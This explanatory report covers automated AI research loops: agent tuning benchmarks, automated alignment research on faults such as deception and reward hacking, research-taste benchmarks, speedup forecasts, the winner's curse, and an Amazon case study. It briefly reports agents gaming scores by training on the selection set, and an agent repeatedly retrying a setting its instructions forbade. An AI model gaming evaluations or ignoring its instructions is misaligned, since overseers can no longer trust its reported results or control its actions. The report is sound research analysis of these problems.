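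The agents came closest to people's results where they could edit the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-6 Astra saw from the logs that commands were running in the wrong Python environment. Fixing this raised the number of solved validation tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150 without further training. If the human-tuned model ran on the original harness, the same fix might have helped it too. Still, Kimi K3 reached 51.7% on the benchmark without changing the harness, so training alone accounts for most of the gain.

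Most of the agents' changes were modest, such as filtering data and adjusting hyperparameters. The agents also spent some time on avoidable mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to continue training a saved model, but in three attempts a wrong file path made it start from random weights instead. When it corrected the path and changed nothing else, the number of validation tasks solved rose from 0 to 12 out of 50.

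### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has compared agents with its own researchers on problems in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes work from April on training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is

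performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

so 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher and 1 means that it does as well as it possibly could.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

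The agents worked far more hours than the people did. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were probably similar, though. At $150 an hour, the rate that a later Anthropic study paid researchers, 112 hours would cost about $17,000. So the result supports the claim that a company can make much more progress on such a problem for the same money, but it doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

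The best method only partly carried over to other tasks. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method, which had nearly solved the problem on small models, on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. This was one idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't prove that such findings never transfer. But Anthropic says that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with.

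In a study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to prevent this. Teams of five agents worked on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in open models of two to seven billion parameters. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the loop optimised the geometric mean of the improvements. That mean is zero if any improvement is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Candidates that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

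The best methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. The leading method for each fault also improved results on a held-out benchmark, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This suggests that a loop's findings are more likely to transfer if they have to satisfy several different tests at once.

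Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was far from even, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The researchers never saw results or had a chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150.

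In another experiment, they started 30 agent runs from the researchers' ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups ended up with similar scores, so a good first idea from an expert added little once the benchmarks were in place. Earlier written work seemed to matter more. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the agents' literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

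The same study contains the best sign so far that such loops can help with production models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for this kind of audit, while Anthropic's training has to do much more than score well on ten faults.

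### Choosing what to study

In all these comparisons, people chose the problem and the way to measure success. TASTE, a benchmark that Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published in August 2026, instead tests whether a model can identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the answers on 60% of the 92 pairs at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

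The models did worse than people on TASTE, but the best of them beat the experts on TasteVal. This contrast calls for caution, partly because research proposals are hard to judge. People agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after the raters had discussed their scores and Baig, Joren and Benton had kept only the confident ones. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no such chance to talk and revise. The reply conceded this but argued that changing how long a model reasons is a more principled way to give it extra thought. A more basic problem is that the answers record which proposals people preferred, not how the studies turned out. A model that disagrees with the researchers could be right, and nobody has run all the proposed studies to find out.

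Models also have trouble predicting what their own experiments will show. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive experiments and forecast which would meet a threshold fixed in advance. The agents were weak at judging their own proposals, which can waste a limited budget even if they then run every experiment correctly.

When agents are free to change anything, many make cautious changes. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and altered things like the training budget or hyperparameters. These averaged 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result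 scores 1. The 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226.

More reasoning effort raised the share of these deeper changes from 8% to 64%, so some of their advantage may come from the extra reasoning rather than the type of change.

Skilled people, like agents, seem to combine known techniques when they have a few days and a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions in TasteVal, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined known techniques.

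### How much faster could research go?

If agents can match experts at running experiments but not at choosing problems, the effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the work consists of experiments. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors, gives a first estimate:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of time spent on work a loop can take over, and *s* is how many times as fast the loop does it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on tuning. A loop that is ten times as fast cuts those 50 days to 5. The other 50 days remain, so the project takes 55 days and goes 1.8 times as fast.

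The table gives the overall speedup for other cases. The 2.3 is borrowed from TasteVal.

| Share of time a loop can take over | Loop 2.3 times as fast | Loop 10 times as fast | Loop takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once an automated loop is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps unless it can also take over more of the work. If a loop handles half the work, making it infinitely fast only doubles the overall pace.

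The formula can underestimate or overestimate the speedup. It assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when experiments are easier to run, people may settle by trial what they used to settle by long discussion, which raises *p*. A loop also creates work. If people in the 100-day project need an extra 10 days to check what the agents found, the project takes 65 days and the speedup falls to 1.5.

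### The case for faster acceleration

Those who expect a larger effect point out that better algorithms account for much of AI's recent progress, and that these loops improve algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If research went 1.8 times as fast and progress rose in proportion, the yearly gain would be about 6<sup>1.8</sup>, or roughly 25-fold. The true figure would probably be lower, because improvements tend to get harder to find, but even a modest speedup in research can have a large effect when progress compounds.

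Progress in AI could also speed up the loop itself, which Amdahl's law does not account for. Karpathy's agent made a small model's training 11% faster, and Sonnet 5 helped align a version of the more capable Opus 4.8. If each generation of models is better at research and so produces the next one sooner, *s* and perhaps *p* keep rising.

Jaffe and Sherburn fed their results into a forecast of this kind, the AI Futures Model. It calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Under the model's existing settings, taste doubled with about every 8-point rise on a general index of AI capability. TasteVal's recent trend implies that it doubles every 4.6 points.

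With that change, improvements in taste were enough to make progress accelerate on its own in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations are based on the assumptions that the trend since December 2025 continues, that it applies to the much larger experiments at leading companies, and that skill at choosing problems improves at the same rate. The last assumption is uncertain, because the TASTE results suggest that models are still weak at judging proposals, and the results don't show how fast models are improving. The figures are also based on the trend in compute efficiency, and using the slower trend in final scores would give much less dramatic figures.

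### The case for bottlenecks

Compute is the most obvious constraint. AI researchers in two interview studies that Rank and colleagues cite named it as a main limit on automating their work. Agents can propose thousands of experiments, but somebody has to decide which ones to run on the available GPUs.

Better taste eases this constraint, since a researcher who needs fewer experiments gets more from the same machines. But TasteVal ran one experiment at a time on one GPU, and its multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware, not a reduction in the hardware needed. A large company runs many experiments at once, and nobody has measured how much better the agents' choices would be in that setting.

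Some people doubt that research taste can keep improving without many more experiments. The forum comment *Research is exploration* argues that taste comes from experience of what works, and that it becomes outdated as a field moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, a model trained on last year's findings may choose well among familiar techniques but badly among new ones. AI companies would then have to keep spending compute on experiments just to maintain their agents' judgment.

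Tuning loops are also limited by how well their results transfer to large models. They are fast because their tests are small, and the evidence is mixed on whether gains from small tests hold at larger scale. The methods from the August alignment study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the method from April made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. When a finding must be confirmed in a training run that takes weeks, agents cannot shorten the wait. They can only propose better candidates, so that fewer of these runs are wasted.

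People's share of the work may matter most. Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to an economic model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could sustain algorithmic progress without growing human effort. If AI runs the whole laboratory, it could do so at most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it could do so only at the upper half of those values, and at none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

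AI companies do not seem close to handing everything over to agents. According to *rTaste*, METR examined the use of agents inside four leading companies in 2026 and saw no sign that any company left its research agenda or budgets to agents. So for now, estimates that assume people stay in the process, like those from Amdahl's law, are probably a better guide than models of a fully automated laboratory.

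## Whether a kept improvement survives fresh measurement

The strongest experts in TasteVal checked how noisy their scores were before trusting a small improvement. Loops need this check even more than people do, because they compare many candidates and keep the one that scores best. Part of a loop's recorded gain can therefore be luck, which disappears when someone measures the result again on new data. The lucky part can be negligible or larger than the real improvement, depending mostly on how many test items the loop uses.

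### The winner's curse

Suppose a loop tests four equally good rewrites of a chatbot's instructions on 16 questions. One of them will probably get more answers right than the others by chance. The loop keeps it and records a gain, although nothing has improved. On 16 new questions, that rewrite would do no better on average than the other three. The best-scoring of several noisy candidates tends to look better than it is, which is called the winner's curse and is the form of Goodhart's law that comes from chance.

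Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size. The candidates' true effects vary with standard deviation *s*, and measurement adds noise with standard deviation *e*. If one test item contributes noise variance *v*, then *n* items give *e*² = *v*/*n*. The derivation has four steps:

1. Measured effects vary because of both sources, so their standard deviation is σ = √(*s*² + *e*²).
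2. The best of *K* candidates scores, on average, κσ above the group's mean. Here κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.
3. On average, only a share *h* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real.
4. The rest is luck, so

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*) × σ × κ

In an example with four candidates, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the noise variance is 0.05 per item. With 16 items, *e*² is 0.05/16, or about 0.0031, so *e* is 5.6 points. σ is √(1² + 5.6²) = 5.7 points and *h* is 0.03, so the overstatement is 0.97 × 5.7 × 1.03 = 5.7 points. The table shows the same calculation for larger selection sets.

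| Items in the selection set | Noise *e* | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A small selection set also leads to worse choices. With perfect measurement, the best of four candidates would be 1.03 points better than the average, but with 16 items the one the loop picks is only 0.2 points better. Testing more candidates on the same 16 items helps little. With 16 candidates instead of four, the real lead rises to 0.3 points and the overstatement rises to 9.7 points.

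The *e* in the formula covers only noise that differs between candidates. All candidates are compared with the same incumbent, so if it scored low by chance on these items, they all look better by the same amount. This shared error does not affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero if the loop draws new items for each decision. Most loops reuse their items, so the formula strictly applies only to the first decision.

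It also describes the best candidate before the acceptance rule is applied, and applying the rule can make the bias worse. For example, if a single candidate lowers true accuracy by 5.6 points, one standard deviation of the noise with 16 items, a loop that keeps anything with a higher score will still accept it about 16% of the time. When it does, the candidate will appear to have raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

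The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much luck alone could have lowered the score in Karpathy's best-documented session. If none of the 126 changes had made any difference, noise of 0.001 bits per byte between training runs would still have lowered the best score by about 0.0026, less than a tenth of the actual improvement.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this on small Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The models had three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model was shown some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop kept the best version if it beat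 the current instruction on the selection set, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The held-out set was a further 600 items that the loop never used.

In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on the held-out set. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC at least 75% of first-round candidates were real improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger models did not propose much better changes.

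Hu and Tang pre-registered the main experiment, writing down their hypotheses before the first run. They used eight random seeds per setting. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 256 items |
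|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not improve. Someone who saw only the loop's log would have thought the new instructions were a clear improvement.

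The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, at 16 times the cost per candidate. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because there was little to gain by rewriting the instruction.

For changes accepted in the first round, the formula predicted the average overstatement well. It predicted 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64, and the observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. It was much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, it predicted 7.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 12.9, averaged over only four changes. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a selection set is far too small, but not for correcting a particular result.

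Later changes overstated their gains less than the formula implies. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.2 points, while the formula gives 9.7. This may be because luck has already raised the incumbent's score, and a new candidate has to beat that score on the same items, which works like a stricter acceptance rule. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and say their data fit the idea but do not prove it.

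### Starting from something that already works

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, but companies more often want to tune a system that someone has already worked on, which leaves less to gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages are less reliable than the main experiment because the researchers added four of the eight seeds after seeing the first results.

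The same problem affects established tools. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, evolves a population of instructions instead of keeping a single incumbent. When it started from its own best earlier result and used 16 items, it appeared to gain 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

However, using more items did not make GEPA's instructions better. With 256 items, the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9 points, not significantly different from those with 16. Each test used less of the budget with the small set, so GEPA could try about ten times as many instructions in total. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, chose from almost the same list of instructions with either set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small selection set can therefore be a reasonable way to search on a limited budget, provided nobody treats its scores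 as the result.

### Why stricter acceptance did not help

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before replacing the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A significance test accepts a candidate only if chance would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
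- A Bayesian rule uses a pilot run to estimate how often changes help, and discounts measured gains accordingly.

The Bayesian rule improved single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. But over whole runs with a reused set, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment found no benefit from these rules over whole runs but doesn't establish that they do harm.

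The significance test did worse, ending 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. Sixteen items are seldom enough evidence to pass such a test, even for a large improvement. In eight runs with the smaller model, a total of two changes passed the test, while greedy acceptance kept 22, 18 of which were real improvements.

Lock-in may be another reason, since it already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. In one small trial, the loop removed lock-in by drawing new selection items every round. It accepted twice as many changes as it did with lock-in, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Each new draw gives a harmful candidate another chance to score well by luck. The trial covered only three seeds and one task, so it is weak evidence at most.

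These results depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Here, missing an improvement was worse than accepting a bad change, because the first few improvements were large. A strict rule makes more sense when large gains are unlikely and every accepted change has a drawback, such as more code to maintain.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Both the results so far and theory suggest that nobody should trust a test set after using it many times. Adaptive overfitting occurs when people use test results to decide what to try next, so their choices gradually fit the particular items in the test.

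In the worst case, reusing a test can raise a score without any skill. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees each set's score. They flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on that test and about 50% on any other.

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, so this should have happened to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who labelled the images.

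Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each one-point improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Newer models also lost less accuracy than older ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an approach from before modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because researchers had more old results to learn from when they designed them.

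Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets. They could recover almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies by including only the easiest new images. A company can learn from this that an improvement on a reused test is probably real if the test is large, but the score itself may not hold on new data, even from the same source.

Data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, support the same view on a larger scale. During a competition, entrants see their score on one part of the test data, but their score on a hidden part determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Most organisers had split the data at random, so harder items in the hidden part could not explain a gap between the scores. The two scores were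 usually close. Even among the top entries, any overfitting typically came to less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

Most of the competitions with large gaps had either a non-random split or a very small test set. Three had only 90, 209 and 400 items in the visible part, about the range that Hu and Tang studied.

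*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a physics competition that used something close to a tuning loop. The team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its visible score, then fell from first place to eighth on the hidden data. The leading scores were close together, so the fall does not necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy, but it does show that automatic tuning can produce a lead that disappears on new data.

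### The ladder

These studies show that adaptive overfitting is usually mild, but they don't guarantee that it will be in the next loop. Methods from the theory of adaptive data analysis offer a guarantee by limiting what people can learn about the test data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that people can safely reuse a held-out set many times if an algorithm controls how much each answer reveals about it, a method they called the reusable holdout.

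Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simple version for competitions. It compares each new entry with the best so far:

1. It computes the entry's error on the test data.
2. If the error is lower than the previous best by more than a fixed margin, it publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

The person with the random answers would learn almost nothing from the ladder, because it would return the same number nearly every time. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 therefore hardly increases the ladder's error.

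On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because little overfitting had occurred. It seems to have few drawbacks and to protect mainly against unusual cases. It still needs enough data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

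### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used the same theory in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to explain why agents that tune models on a reused selection set so rarely overfit. They argue that good strategies are short. A strategy such as "a 12-layer network with this optimizer and that batch size" is too short to contain details about thousands of individual test items.

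The description-length bound makes this precise. Suppose a model depends on the selection set only through a description, and the list of *M* possible descriptions was fixed before anyone saw the data. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|error on the selection set − true error| ≤ √( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

for all *M* descriptions at once. For any one model, the chance that *n* random items give a badly misleading score shrinks exponentially with *n*. With *M* models, the chance that at least one score misleads is at most *M* times as large. Since only the logarithm of *M* enters the bound, a long list of possible strategies needs surprisingly few extra items.

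To test the explanation, Bertran and colleagues ran loops modelled on autoresearch on eight datasets, including census records, gene activity, images and text. An agent running on Claude Opus tuned a model for up to several hundred iterations, using only the model's scores on the selection set. Each time the model reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent then had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without seeing the selection set or the first agent's code or log.

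In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score or beat it. The three failures were on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents that received an empty summary did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the rebuilt models' gains depended on the summaries. Although one language model had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults, 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance. With eight tokens, performance fell sharply.

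The 5% margin is generous. Karpathy's agent improved its score by just under 3% in its best-documented session, so a rebuilt model could lose that entire gain and still pass. The bound for 32-token summaries is also too loose to be very useful, because it allows an error of about 20 percentage points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items. More direct evidence comes from a held-out set that the agents never saw, where scores stayed close to those on the selection set throughout, on all eight datasets.

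### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the ladder to limit the tuning agents' feedback after each trial to whether the new model had beaten the best so far. These agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. Knowing the exact score apparently added little, perhaps because the agents mostly chose between approaches with clearly different results.

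This version gives a much tighter guarantee. The researchers limited each run to 50 trials and seven improvements. The first trial always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, so there are about 14 million possible histories of feedback and at most that many final models. With 5,000 items, the bound is 4.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence for all seven improvements together. A more exact calculation for accuracy scores lowers it to 2.5 points or less. The actual differences from the held-out set were between 0 and 1.9 points.

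One-bit feedback is an easy safeguard to add to a loop, because the evaluator still computes and stores the full score and only withholds it from the agent. Whoever runs the loop must set the limits on trials and improvements in advance, since choosing them after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee. One drawback is that the agent cannot tell a narrow failure from a large one, which might matter more on harder problems than these.

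### When the agent can read the answers

The theory also predicts when agents should overfit. If a gain depends on details of the selection set, a short summary cannot contain those details, so a fresh agent should be unable to reproduce the gain. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents the selection set, including the correct answers, and telling them to maximise their score on it by any means.

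The agents overfitted heavily. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the selection set than on the held-out set. Agents trained their models on the selection set in every task, either by mixing it into the training data or by adding a final round of training on it. In language modelling, for example, the agent added a second phase that trained only on the selection set.

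When fresh agents tried to reproduce the models from 128-token summaries, they fell clearly short at all 38 of these checkpoints, so the method caught every case of overfitting. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, a false alarm rate of about 9%. The method could be a useful audit when no held-out data are left, although it requires training the model again.

Besides giving agents access to the answers, the experiment used smaller selection sets in five of the eight tasks, with CIFAR-10 going from 5,000 images to 200 and ImageNet from 25,000 to 500. Two tasks had deliberately wrong labels, which reward memorising. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the aggressive instructions or the access contributed on their own. But the agents' methods required the data, which is a strong reason to keep the selection set where the agent cannot read it.

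### Why the findings differ

Hu and Tang found large overstatements and Bertran and colleagues found almost none, mostly because their selection sets differed in size. Hu and Tang used 16 to 256 items. Seven of Bertran and colleagues' eight datasets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, and the eighth had five million tokens of text. The table applies both theories to each size. The first result again assumes four candidates, a true spread of 1 point and a noise variance of 0.05, and the second assumes 50 trials with up to seven improvements.

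| Items in the selection set | Expected overstatement of the best of four (points) | One-bit ladder's guarantee (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 | ±83 |
| 256 | 1.2 | ±21 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | ±4.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | ±1.5 |

The guarantee is useless with 16 items, because short strategies and one-bit feedback cannot make up for such a small sample. Luck hardly matters with 50,000 items unless the loop is meant to find improvements of a few hundredths of a point.

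Hiding the selection items prevents an agent from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent the loop from choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the model never saw the selection items, and the scores were still up to 20 points too high. A large selection set protects against luck, but agents with access to it can still train on it, as they did on three tasks where Bertran and colleagues kept the set at full size.

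The size of the real differences between candidates also matters. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues compared ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so a one-point error could hardly change the ranking. Once a loop has found the easy improvements, it compares candidates that differ by a fraction of a point. A selection set that was large enough on the first night can therefore be too small by the tenth.

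Code and complex agent tasks are less well studied. Hu and Tang tested only short instructions. *Compiled Agency* (2026) had coding agents write programs to play games such as StarCraft II. It re-scored saved versions on hidden tests and found the pattern that theory predicts for reused data. Tasks with random outcomes add another source of noise, which should make the winner's curse larger.

### How to report a gain

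The simplest protection is to measure the starting and final versions on items the search did not use. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an autoresearch system that uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper recommends reserving a separate test set for the final report.

Checking a kept improvement on new items takes few extra evaluations. A loop with 20 rounds, four candidates per round, and each candidate scored on 16 items uses 1,280 evaluations. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new items adds 128. Hu and Tang found that this check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so 64 items are too few to confirm a modest gain, though they can reveal a greatly inflated one.

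The check also needs to be large relative to the selection set. With 256 selection items, the figure the loop reported had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a 64-item check. The small check was right on average, but its individual results varied more.

A simple formula gives the number of new items needed:

standard error of the gain = √(*v*/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of new items and *v* is roughly the share of items on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the two versions differ on 20% of items, the standard error is 5.6 points with 64 items and 2 points with 500. With 500 items, a real gain of 4 points is about twice the standard error, the usual minimum for calling it more than chance.

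If training is also random, both versions need several new runs. If the noise between runs is 0.001 bits per byte, five runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.0006 for the difference. The test text may add further uncertainty.

A useful report of a loop's result therefore includes:

- the gain on new items, with its standard error, as the main result
- the gain on the selection set, the number of items in it and the number of candidates tried
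- whether the agent could read the selection items, saw only scores, or saw only whether each candidate had won

If the gain on new items is smaller than about two standard errors, evaluators should report no clear improvement, however much the selection score rose. Once someone uses the result to choose another version or restart the search, the new items become part of the selection set, and the next check requires different ones.

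## Who changes direction when progress stalls

A loop can measure every candidate correctly and still stop improving. Hill climbing tends to end at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves, though a very different version would score higher. People who tune by hand often notice that their last ten changes made no difference and try another approach. In a loop, either a person has to notice and change the approach, or the designers have to automate that step.

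The most detailed account from a business comes from Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes running Karpathy's loop on two parts of the company's book recommendations for twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments in total.

### Two systems for recommending books

The first system turns each of tens of millions of books into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books likely to interest the same customer lie close together. Its loop optimised Recall@6. For each purchase in the test data, the evaluator finds the six books nearest to the one the customer bought and checks whether the customer's next purchase is among them:

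Recall@6 = purchases whose next book is among the six nearest / purchases tested

A score of 3.79% means about 38 hits per 1,000 purchases. The measure counts only the first six recommendations because customers see roughly that many at once.

The second system sorts millions of books into nested clusters by giving each book a short sequence of codes. Books with the same first code share a broad cluster, and books with the same first two codes share a narrower one inside it. The main score is weighted coherence:

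weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first, second and third levels. If they were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the score would be 0.67. Assigning books to clusters at random gives 0.26.

Separate teams developed the two systems, and their trials differed enormously in cost.

| | Embedding system | Clustering system |
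|---|---|---|
| Time per trial | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| Relative cost per trial | About 760 | 1 |
| Trials | Over 60, in 6 runs | Over 150, in 15 runs |
| What the agent could change | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
| Work behind the hand-tuned version | Four engineer-weeks | Two to three days |
| Hand-tuned score | 3.79% | 0.348 |
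| Loop's best score | 6.90% | 0.735 |

### Five recurring failures

Infrastructure faults wasted the most trials. In one clustering run, the agent produced batches ten times as large as before, and the evaluator could not process them within its ten-minute limit. Eleven trials in a row failed before a person stepped in. In the embedding system, such faults ruined 18% of trials.

The agents also repeated known failures. The clustering agent had instructions not to retry training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because this caused overfitting. It retried at least six times, usually reasoning that the circumstances had changed. An agent can see only part of a long history at once, but this warning was in its instructions, so storing more notes would not have been enough. A script that rejected the forbidden setting would probably have worked better.

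A third failure was stagnation. One clustering run spent five consecutive trials on small changes to the same architecture, and the scores varied by no more than 0.008 in either direction. The agents also ignored the computing resources a trial would need. The embedding agent proposed a graph-based model that needed far more GPU memory than the existing one, without evaluating whether the likely gain justified it.

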